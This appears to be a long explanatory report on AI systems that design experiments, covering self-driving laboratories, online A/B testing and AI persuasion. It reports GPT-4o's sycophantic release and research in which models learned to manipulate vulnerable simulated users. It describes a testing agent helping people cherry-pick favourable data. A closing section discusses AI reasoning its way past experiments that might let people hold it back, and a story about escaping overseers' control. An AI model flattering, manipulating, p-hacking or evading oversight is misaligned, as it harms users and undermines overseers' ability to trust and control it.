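A model may be able to design a better experiment than it proposes when asked only what to do next. *Designing Informative Actions* (Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of models on 30 invented research problems, each with a budget. In one version, a model only had to name a type of experiment, and fixed rules filled in the details. The resulting experiments yielded 13% as much information per unit of cost as the best experiment the budget allowed. When the model had to specify everything, including the number of repeats, the figure rose to between 53% and 77%. The 13% mainly reflects the fixed rules, since every model got the same score, but the higher figures show that these models could design reasonable experiments when required to specify the details.

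Another approach lets the model judge the evidence and a program choose the experiment. This works only if the model's probabilities are reliable. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with EDB-Bio, a benchmark of real biological hypotheses. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a gene more active in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true.

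Igoe and colleagues scored the models' probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true hypothesis, 0 for a false one). Lower is better, and because half of the hypotheses were true, always answering 50% would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than that, within statistical error. Their probabilities were still informative, since the models gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four. But the probabilities were generally too low, and the models revised them more than the evidence justified. Some of the low probabilities may have been reasonable without the information that half of the hypotheses were true. Telling the models to start from 50% helped only modestly.

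Igoe and colleagues then trained Ibis0, an open model with 30 billion parameters (small by current standards), to give better probabilities. They combined it with an explicit rule for choosing among 16 experiments whose results were hidden. For each experiment, a second model generates one possible result that supports the claim being tested and one that doesn't. Ibis0 estimates how each result would change the probability it gives the claim, and a program picks the experiment with the largest expected information gain.

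This system gained 0.155 bits from its first experiment. Models that chose for themselves gained at most 0.062 bits, and random choice gained 0.023. The small system therefore gained about 2.5 times as much information as the best of the much larger models. The explicit rule was essential, because Ibis0 did no better than the others without it. The effect of the training is less clear, because the larger models did not use the rule in this comparison.

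The 2.5-fold advantage may also overstate the practical benefit. Igoe and colleagues used another version of Ibis0 to measure the information gained, which could favour a system built on a closely related model. In one of the three areas of biology, the best large model did about as well as the system. Over a whole series of experiments, the system was only slightly better than Claude Opus 5 at reaching the truth.

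Models don't always use tools well. In the tests by Deb and colleagues, models with access to statistical tools ran more calculations and fewer interventions, and their scores fell. The coding agents in Wen and Liu's laboratory campaigns could write their own programs for choosing experiments, but most of the trials failed. The large gains came when people built a good procedure into the software. Developers can do the same, so a model's weak score without such a procedure is poor evidence that the finished system will choose experiments badly.

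A model can also learn to choose experiments well through training, like the neural networks described earlier. Karim and Keon trained a small program on synthetic data, and it beat all five language models in new campaigns on such data. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the game Twenty Questions. They rewarded it for the expected information gain of each question, calculated over a list of 200 animals. It then guessed more animals correctly, and also more plants, celebrities and countries, which it had not trained on. It took about 39 seconds per game, compared with 40 minutes for a method that calculates the information gain during play.

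Kriz and colleagues also trained a version on diseases and had it question a simulated patient. The share of correct final answers rose from 90.5% to 94.7% for skin diseases and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties. Each group had fewer than 100 cases, so chance could explain both gains. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for the information it gained over two steps. It learned to collect background facts that were useless by themselves but made the next test informative. A model rewarded one step at a time did this much less well.

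Training can also teach a model false assumptions about the world. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a list that contained only mammals, the question "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward, because the answer was always yes. The model then became worse at identifying animals that weren't mammals than it had been before training.

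## What have laboratories run by AI achieved, and with how much human help?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. Unlike work with recorded data or simulations, these experiments can be disrupted by spills and jammed instruments. Self-driving laboratories have made a protein more cheaply and have run for more than a week with little attention. But people still prepare the materials, repair faulty measurements and choose the questions. One laboratory also announced that it had made new materials, but outside chemists say they were not new.

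Self-driving laboratories are older than today's language models. In 2009, Ross King and colleagues reported that Adam, a robot built to study yeast, had proposed which genes produce certain enzymes and tested those proposals. The results supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. In 2020, a group at the University of Liverpool put a robot arm on wheels to use the instruments in an ordinary chemistry laboratory. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten quantities, and found mixtures that used light to make hydrogen about six times as fast as the ones it started with. In both projects, people decided beforehand what the robot could vary and how it would search.

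### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues), a study in which the language model GPT-5 designed experiments to lower the cost of making proteins outside living cells. The method combines DNA that encodes the protein, an extract of bacterial cells and about 20 other ingredients. Many of the ingredients affect one another, so the effect of a change is hard to predict.

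The work went in a loop:

1. GPT-5 designed a plate of up to 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.
2. A program checked that the robots could carry out the design, and rejected it if they couldn't.
3. Robots at Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein each one made.
4. GPT-5 received the results, analysed them, wrote notes and designed the next plates.

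There were six rounds in six months, and people changed something in most of them.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Reworked ingredients that the robots dispensed badly |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Gave GPT-5 the first round's results |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and the extract; gave GPT-5 the internet, analysis software and a rival group's paper |
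| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a checklist written by experts |

The best mixture made a gram of the test protein for $422, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had developed the $698 recipe, called the result "a pretty big deal" in the Scientific American article *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

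Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds, but later in the same paper they mention 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the larger figures. Neither account explains what the extra 100 plates were. They can't have been mainly repeats, because they add about 6,500 new mixtures, roughly as many per plate as the others. For the early rounds, Smith and colleagues count plates whose results went back to GPT-5, so the extra plates may be ones whose results did not. The smaller total also doesn't match the mixtures listed for the six rounds, which add up to only 28,008.

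### How much of the gain was GPT-5's?

Early in the first round, GPT-5 noted that results from copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients and replaced others so that the robots could measure them out accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. By the noise rule given earlier, a drop from 40% to 17% reduces the number of copies of each mixture needed to reliably detect a 10% difference from about 180 to about 32.

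The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 had better extract, better DNA, new software and the rival paper all at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that this makes it hard to say what caused the gain. GPT-5 deserves some of the credit, because before it saw the rival paper it had already proposed several of the cheap ingredients that the $698 recipe relies on.

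People also contributed to the cost saving. The published prices and yields imply that a litre of the old recipe cost $1,676 and a litre of the new one about $1,280. Only about $65 of the saving came from the ingredients that GPT-5 could vary. Almost all the rest came from using less extract and DNA. Ginkgo's staff wrote the standard procedure, which kept the amounts of both the same in every well. GPT-5 may still have helped by finding mixtures that made more protein from less extract.

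The $422 figure also comes from tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' small wells, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, the same recipe made only about a tenth as much protein. That is little more than the old recipe makes in such wells. Smith and colleagues also took the old recipe's yield from the rival paper instead of testing both recipes with the same extract, so differences between the two laboratories may account for part of the gain.

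Smith and colleagues describe the human work as mainly preparing, loading and unloading materials, but they credit eight people with those tasks, eight with making the extract and six with monitoring the robots remotely. Only 2 of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws in GPT-5's design, one because of a mistake in converting units. But the checking program had already rejected other faulty designs. To allow for these rejections, GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed.

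The study also has no comparison group, so we can't tell whether a standard search program with the same robots and budget would have done as well. The result may not carry over to other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 others, a standard test detected six. But GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and today's best models are much more capable.

### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

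The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic materials by mixing powders, baking them and measuring the product with X-rays. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new. *Nature* later published a correction (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

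The main dispute was about what the X-ray measurements showed. X-rays scatter from a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's software compared the measured patterns with those expected from the predicted materials. But in many of the predicted structures, each element had its own fixed place in the crystal. In real materials, two elements often share the same places at random, and the result may be a compound that chemists already know. The critics argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were known compounds of this kind. They also found that the automated analysis of the patterns was not yet reliable.

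If a new material and a known one would produce nearly the same pattern, seeing that pattern does little to show which one is present. Repeating the measurement, however quickly and precisely, may still not show which material the laboratory has made. The laboratory needs a different measurement, or a better analysis that includes the known material among the possibilities.

Sisson reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. That figure doesn't measure how many of its conclusions are correct. The lab still needs human help. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras from bed and try to fix the problem. People also refine the machines and set the direction of research.

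### A success that a control overturned

In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* described work on AI agents that learn from laboratory results. In one study, *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on Google's Gemini models to design short strands of DNA that would stick to one protein and not to others. They did this for two proteins, over three rounds of about 1,000 designs each. Each round took about ten days and cost about $3 per design.

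To test which strands bound myoglobin, a protein found in muscle, the laboratory mixed them with tiny beads coated in the protein, washed away whatever didn't stick, and counted the strands that remained. In the second round, the share of strands that had become at least twice as common rose from 6.5% to 12.4%, an apparent improvement, but tests on bare beads and other proteins showed that many strands stuck to those as well. After correction for the bare beads, the share of new designs that bound myoglobin had fallen from 10.2% to 3.7%. In a wider comparison, 81% of the strands that bound anything bound something other than the target.

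An agent found the reason in the raw counts: nearly all of the indiscriminate strands folded into the same kind of shape. In the third round, the agents designed far fewer strands with that kind of shape, and the share of new designs that bound myoglobin rose to 33.5%. The share of binders that bound only myoglobin rose from 19% to 72%.

Without the bare beads, the agents could easily have done the opposite. Cutts and colleagues report that a program trained on the uncorrected early data learned to favour the sticky shape and made misleading predictions about later designs. More rounds would have added data and raised confidence without correcting the mistake, as happened to the grower who tested her fertiliser at only two levels. The agents did well to interpret the control correctly, but they didn't have to invent it, because the test had included bare beads from the first round.

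The agents analysed the results and designed the strands, while people chose the test conditions and carried out the binding tests and sequencing. According to the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026), Google describes its laboratory work as a research prototype in which scientists still review sequences, check plans and supervise the robots.

It is also unclear how much the agents' reasoning contributed. Cutts and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without feedback or used an ordinary search program, and they switched to a different agent system after the first round. For the other protein, thrombin, the success rate rose from 0% to 42%, but some of that gain came from correcting a basic fault, in which the fixed pieces at the ends of every strand interfered with the section meant to bind. Of the eight thrombin binders tested individually, the four strongest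 were modified versions of published ones. The wholly new designs bound at least seven times more weakly.

### Who finds the fault?

Many experiments go wrong without anyone noticing. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists problems such as silent failures, drift over time, contamination and mixed-up samples. If a self-driving laboratory doesn't detect such a fault, it will record the fault's effect as a real finding.

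In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) used only coloured dyes and water to test how well Google's agents find faults. Their software, VERID, tracks the contents of every container and simulates each set of instructions before the robots act. It once rejected a plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough that was less than a millimetre too short for them.

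The simulation can't catch faults that nobody has modelled. In the first test, an agent diluted dyes in steps meant to halve their concentration, but for most dyes the concentration fell by only about a third at each step. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person then watched the video and found the cause. The pipette tips were so low that they picked up dye settled at the bottom, and some were pressed against the bottom and partly blocked. After the agent raised the tips and changed how it mixed the liquid, each step came close to halving the concentration.

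In the second test, an agent found a harder fault by itself. One of eight pipette channels seemed to deliver 28–47% too little dye. It was also the only channel that had missed an earlier mixing step, because the trough was too short. When the agent repeated the work but left a different channel out of the mixing, the apparent shortage moved to that channel. The original channel had been accurate, and the other seven were adding extra dye that had clung to their tips during mixing. Repeating the original procedure would have made the accurate channel look more and more defective, because the results could not have distinguished a faulty channel from one that had skipped the mixing.

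### How long can a laboratory run alone?

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, can do long stretches of work with little help. Its developers, Wu, Wang and colleagues, described it in a 2025 preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and published the work in *Nature* in November 2026. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and a team of agents searches the literature, plans the experiment, writes the code for the instruments and revises the plan when results come in. The system can coordinate more than 20 types of instrument, according to NetEase Tech's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026).

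In one run, AutoDNA stored a digital file in 78 strands of DNA and read it back without errors. This took 11,382 instrument steps over 203.5 hours. People mainly removed waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them. The run is good evidence of reliability, but the task had a known solution. In another task, AutoDNA's agents could choose which conditions to vary to improve a process for making DNA. After several rounds, they matched the yield that human experts had already published.

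Such a system may be hard to copy elsewhere. In a commentary in *Nature*, James Zou of Stanford University noted that manufacturers give their instruments different programming interfaces. He argued that without a common standard, every autonomous laboratory may have to be custom-engineered.

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a new version of King's robot Eve that combines language models with automated logical reasoning. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, writes that the system starts from what scientists know about yeast, identifies questions, recommends experiments and revises its ideas after the results. King says that people remain essential for setting priorities, judging the wider importance of results and overseeing the ethics. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in their review *Closing the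 Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, call the field's evidence for a full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal".

### How many experiments does a self-driving laboratory save?

A laboratory can succeed by choosing experiments well or by running many of them. To separate the two, researchers use the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a simple method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the laboratory's method needs. The simple method usually picks experiments at random or works through a grid of evenly spaced settings. A factor of 6 means the laboratory gets the same result with a sixth of the experiments.

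The factor by which AI reduces the number of experiments varies widely. In 2020, engineers at Boston University had a robot print and crush small plastic structures to find a tough design. With four variables to adjust, it needed almost 60 times fewer tests than a grid search. A 2025 review by Adesiji, Brown and colleagues, *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, found a median factor of 6 across published studies. In a 2020 study that replayed data on catalysts, Rohr and colleagues found that methods for choosing experiments ranged from slower than random choice to 20 times faster.

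Adesiji and colleagues also found that the saving tends to grow with the number of variables. Suppose each variable has ten settings. With four variables, testing every combination takes 10,000 tests. If each variable affects the result separately, software can adjust them one at a time and needs about 40. With eight variables, testing every combination takes 100 million tests, and the software needs about 80. But if only one exact combination works and all the others fail equally, early results give no guidance and the software saves nothing, as with the combination lock. Most real problems lie between these extremes, because variables interact but similar settings usually give similar results.

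Noise reduces the saving. To improve a mixture step by step, software has to detect that one setting is slightly better than its neighbour, and by the noise rule, doubling the noise quadruples the number of repeats needed. Volk and Abolhasani (2024) found in simulations that imprecise experiments slowed the search and that collecting data faster did not make up for it. So a laboratory may gain more by making its results more consistent, as Ginkgo did by changing its ingredients, than by using a better search method.

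Adesiji and colleagues report that the advantage over random choice, measured by how good the best result is after a fixed number of tests, is largest at about 10 to 20 tests per variable. For a recipe with 20 ingredients, that would be 200 to 400 tests. GPT-5 tested 7,502 mixtures in its first round alone. Its success was therefore due in large part to having many cheap experiments, and does not show that it can find a good recipe with few.

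Delley and colleagues used real robots to compare agents that had to plan a whole experiment in advance with agents that could look at early results before planning the rest. The agents had to identify unknown mixtures of dyes using one plate and a limited supply of pipette tips. They were scored on error, so lower was better. The agents that worked step by step won two of the three contests, by 85 to 205 and by 58 to 162. They lost the other by 307 to 142, after an agent added concentrated dye that overloaded the camera's red channel and measured out small volumes inaccurately. With so few runs, chance could explain some of the differences. But in the contest it lost, the agent's error rose from 247 to 307 as it ran more experiments, because the later measurements were worse than the early ones.

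## What has mass testing on online platforms learned about people?

A large website can test a change on millions of people in a week, at almost no cost per person, because the people are already visiting. By 2017, Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google were each running more than 10,000 such tests a year (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017, *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*). The companies have learned which small changes make people click or buy, often without learning why. Mass testing works much less well when the outcome is rare, slow or highly variable. It also measures the average response, which may be a poor guide to how any one person will respond.

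### How an A/B test works

An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of something, shown to different users. Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a new checkout page would lead more visitors to buy:

1. The shop picks a measure, here the share of visitors who buy, and decides how small a change it wants to be able to detect.
2. It works out how many visitors it needs.
3. Software assigns each visitor at random to the old page (A) or the new one (B), so that apart from the page, the two groups differ only by chance.
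4. Once enough visitors have come, the shop compares the two shares and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.
5. If B did better and harmed nothing else, such as the rate of returned goods, the shop adopts it.

The number of visitors depends on how often the shop is willing to be wrong. By the usual standard, a test of two equally good pages should report a difference only 5% of the time, and a test of a page that really is better by the chosen amount should detect it 80% of the time. With these error rates, the constant in the noise rule given earlier is about 16, so each version needs

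*n* ≈ 16 σ²/Δ²

visitors. When a share *p* of visitors buy, the variance σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for 5%. To detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.1%, the shop needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.001², or 760,000 visitors per version. Half that effect takes four times as many, about 3 million. A shop with 10,000 visitors a day would need five months for the first test and 20 months for the second.

An ordinary A/B test keeps sending half of the visitors to the worse page until it ends. A bandit algorithm balances exploring against exploiting by shifting visitors towards the page that is doing better while the test is running. In Thompson sampling, a common version, the chance that a visitor sees a page equals the current probability that the page is the best one. Suppose 1,000 visitors have seen each page, and 50 bought from A and 65 from B. If the shop had no expectations beforehand, the probability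 that B is better is now about 92%, so about 92% of the next visitors see B. If B's lead was luck, later results will tend to bring that share back down.

The shop loses fewer sales this way, but it takes longer to measure the difference between the pages. With a 90–10 split, it needs 2.8 times as many visitors in total as with an even split to measure the difference equally well. And if the algorithm moves most visitors to B just before a holiday, when people buy more anyway, B will look better than it is unless the shop compares the pages day by day.

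### Most ideas fail, and experts can't tell which

In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the headlines of advertisements on the company's search engine, Bing. Managers gave the idea low priority for more than six months, until an engineer tested it because it was easy to code. Within hours, revenue rose so much that it set off an alarm meant to catch errors. Kohavi and Thomke report that the change increased revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without hurting the main measures of user experience. Before the test, nobody had recognised that this was the best money-making idea in Bing's history.

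Microsoft spent more than $25 million to show content from Facebook and Twitter beside Bing's results, with almost no effect on revenue or use. Kohavi (2012) quotes a professional tester who, after five years of running tests, could guess the outcome only about a third of the time.

Because most ideas fail, many apparent successes are luck. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them really work. The tests detect 80 of those. Of the 900 that don't work, about 22 will look like improvements by chance, since half of the 5% false alarms point upwards. So about 22% of the apparent winners are false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, explain this calculation, and slides by Kohavi (2022) list success rates for several companies:

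| Company | Ideas that succeed | Apparent winners that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26% |

Small tests are much less reliable. Kohavi and colleagues describe a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors responded to one page and 12 of 75 to another, an apparent improvement of 337%. A test that small would rarely detect an effect of realistic size. They calculate that even if one idea in three works, such a result has a 63% chance of being false.

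Large platforms provide the best evidence that cheap testing can substitute for understanding. Bing finds dozens of revenue-related improvements a month, and Kohavi and Thomke write that together these have raised revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year. Kohavi ran Microsoft's testing team, so he had an interest in the method's success, but he also reports high failure rates, which reflect poorly on his colleagues. The tests still depended on knowledge, because somebody had to propose the ideas. A company that tried random changes to its software would probably have a much lower success rate than 10%.

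### Why some outcomes stay expensive to measure

Advertisers want to know whether a campaign earned more than it cost. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 large experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an estimated return of 20% might therefore have lost 30% or gained 70%.

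Advertising returns are hard to measure because people's spending varies so much compared with the cost of showing them an advertisement. Lewis and Rao often found that the standard deviation of spending was ten times the average. Suppose a shop's customers spend $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The campaign costs 20 cents per person and the shop keeps half of each sale as profit, so it needs 40 cents of extra sales per person to break even. The shop needs 16 × 100² / 0.4², or 1 million, people in each group to tell a campaign that breaks even from one that does nothing. Telling a 10% return from breaking even requires detecting a difference of 4 cents in sales per person, which takes 100 million people in each group, and few companies have that many customers.

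Analysts can reduce the noise by adjusting for how much each person spent before the test. A Microsoft team reported in 2013 that such a method cut the variance of some of Bing's measures by about half. That halves the number of people required, but most advertisers still can't run a test with 50 million people per group.

The number of users a test needs grows in proportion to the rarity of the event it measures. If something happens to one user in 10,000, detecting a 10% increase takes about 16 million users per version. A service could therefore measure precisely whether a redesign pleases people and still miss a rise in rare, serious harm.

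Adding more users to a test doesn't shorten the wait for long-term effects. A company that wants to know whether a change will make people leave within a year has to wait a year, by which time the service and its competitors may have changed. Platforms therefore usually rely on a proxy, something they can measure quickly and hope will predict the outcome they care about.

### Tests that change people

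Some experiments try to change how people feel or what they believe. In 2014 Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported one on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week, Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, but only about one fewer per thousand words they wrote.

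That is about 0.02 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from the group that saw fewer positive posts and one from its control group, the first would have used the smaller share of positive words about 50.6% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Counting words is also a crude way to measure feelings, since "not happy" contains a positive word. The study caused an outcry because Facebook hadn't asked the users for specific consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern.

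Conversations with AI have much larger effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss British political issues with 76,977 people, who rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points on average, compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was about 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

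A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for research and good results. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to a charity.

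AI's advantage over debaters seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The conversations were by text, with paid volunteers, so the results may not apply to people who can stop reading whenever they like.

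### Does an average effect help to predict one person?

Of the participants who opposed a policy at the start of the 2026 study, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people. An AI that planned to talk to a million similar opponents could expect to persuade roughly half of them, but it would be much less sure whether it would persuade any particular one.

An experiment can't directly measure the effect on one person, because nobody can see what that person would have thought without the conversation. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10, or that a fifth of the people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. To predict who will respond, an experimenter has to compare types of people, and those estimates are noisier because each type contains fewer participants.

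The 2025 study tested whether knowing more about a person helps. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons, and some had also been trained on data that included age, gender and political views. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than a point. The AI had far less information than a platform with years of somebody's messages would have.

The average is enough for some purposes. A political campaign needs a certain number of votes and doesn't much care whose they are. But someone who needs a particular official's agreement can't make up for a refusal by persuading a stranger. They would have to watch how the official responds during the conversation and adjust.

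### How a platform can learn the wrong thing

A test can measure its proxy accurately and still favour a harmful change. Bing once had a bug that showed people very poor search results. Kohavi reports, in an excerpt quoted by Greg Linden (2012), that the number of different searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again, and they clicked on advertisements because the ordinary results were useless. Linden recalls that pop-up advertisements at Amazon won their A/B tests and stayed up for months before the company could show that they were reducing customers' long-term satisfaction and spending.

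The same thing happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind it, GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been keeping the model from agreeing too readily.

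OpenAI's automatic tests of a new version of GPT-4o looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the model. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

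A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The test showed that users liked the answers, and apparently they did, but OpenAI also wanted the answers to be good for them. The testers' vague unease was better evidence about that than any number of thumbs-up ratings.

Research suggests that models trained on people's reactions can learn to please or persuade at the expense of accuracy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a program that predicts how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. Letting the program choose among at least 12 replies made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but added only about 0.6 points for the leading companies' models. Across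 the study, the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from users simulated by language models. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. An A/B test that averaged over everybody could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how often such training leads to manipulation of real people.

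### AI agents that run the tests

In 2026 several companies described AI agents that propose changes to a recommendation system, the software that chooses what each user sees, and test those changes on real users. At YouTube, agents based on Google's Gemini models write and train new versions and put the most promising into live tests. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, report that the agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while engineers ran between one and ten. Engineers still supply the initial research idea and review the results.

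Six of the nine changes that Wang and colleagues list brought a clear site-wide gain, of between 0.03% and 0.08%. On average, the agents' changes did better than 64% of those that engineers had launched in the previous six months. Only a huge platform could detect gains this small, because detecting a gain of 0.05% takes about 64 million users per version for a measure whose standard deviation equals its average. The agents also have to wait days or weeks for evidence of what users want in the longer term.

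*AgentX* (2026) describes a similar system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The system produced 374 ideas in three weeks, of which 106 passed a review that included people. It tested 100 on users, and 10 were good enough to launch. Engineers' ideas were about 1.9 times as likely to be good enough, but each AI worker ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, and produced 3.7 times as much benefit per week. Nearly two thirds of the rejected ideas failed because another experiment was already using the setting they would have changed.

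Another Kuaishou system seemed to beat human experts in a direct comparison. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent raised the value of sales by 4.8% after five rounds of live tests in eight days, while experts raised it by 2.7% in 14 days. The confidence intervals are 2.4% to 7.3% for the agent and −0.2% to 5.6% for the experts, so chance could explain the difference in sales, though the difference in time is clearer. People checked the agent's plans for risks to the system but did not alter them.

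Running more tests also gives useless changes more chances to look like improvements. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this problem in an agent at the games company NetEase that tests changes on stored data before people decide which to try on users. The agent keeps any change that scores better than the current version, then compares later changes with that score. Lucky scores therefore accumulate and look like steady progress. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and each score has a typical error of 0.1%, the best score will rise by about 0.25% although nothing has improved. That would be several times the size of a real gain at YouTube. The agent can avoid this by measuring each apparent winner again on fresh data before building on it.

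Meta, Facebook's parent company, gives its testing agent a smaller role. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) had hoped that it would generate ideas and make decisions, but *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* reports that 45% of requests are just for results or an analysis of them. Ordinary code calculates every number in the agent's reports, and people decide what to launch. The agent is good at finding faults. In ten minutes it discovered that one measure was counting some events twice, which would otherwise have taken about a day to find.

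In some sessions, though, the agent helped people get the result they wanted, for example by suggesting that they remove days on which their change had done badly. Some users asked it to search for any week in which their change looked successful. If a change does nothing and somebody checks 20 independent measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. Such a search used to take an analyst hours, but the agent can do it in seconds. Meta now audits the agent's sessions for such searches, and Daley and colleagues argue that launch decisions should rest on measures and a test length fixed before the experiment starts.

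## How far can reasoning and simulation replace experiments?

Experiments take time and money, and somebody may notice them, so an AI that could work out their results by thinking would be much harder to hold back. Reasoning can replace an experiment if the AI can answer the question from data it already has. Simulation can replace one if the AI knows the rules of the system and has enough computing power to calculate what follows from them. People disagree about how often either condition holds.

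### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known case for reasoning is a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, one per second, and the flickers encode a picture of about 4 million bits. Ten years later a second picture arrives, then a third. From these pictures people work out the physics of the senders' universe, and over the ages that follow they learn the senders' psychology and escape their control, all within three of the senders' days. The people represent a superintelligence, and the slow, not very intelligent senders represent us.

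Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, perhaps not as the favourite theory but as "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He accepts that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with. But he thinks these limits are far above anything people achieve. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, which would need infinite computing power. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, favours the shorter programs, and applies Bayes' rule to them all.

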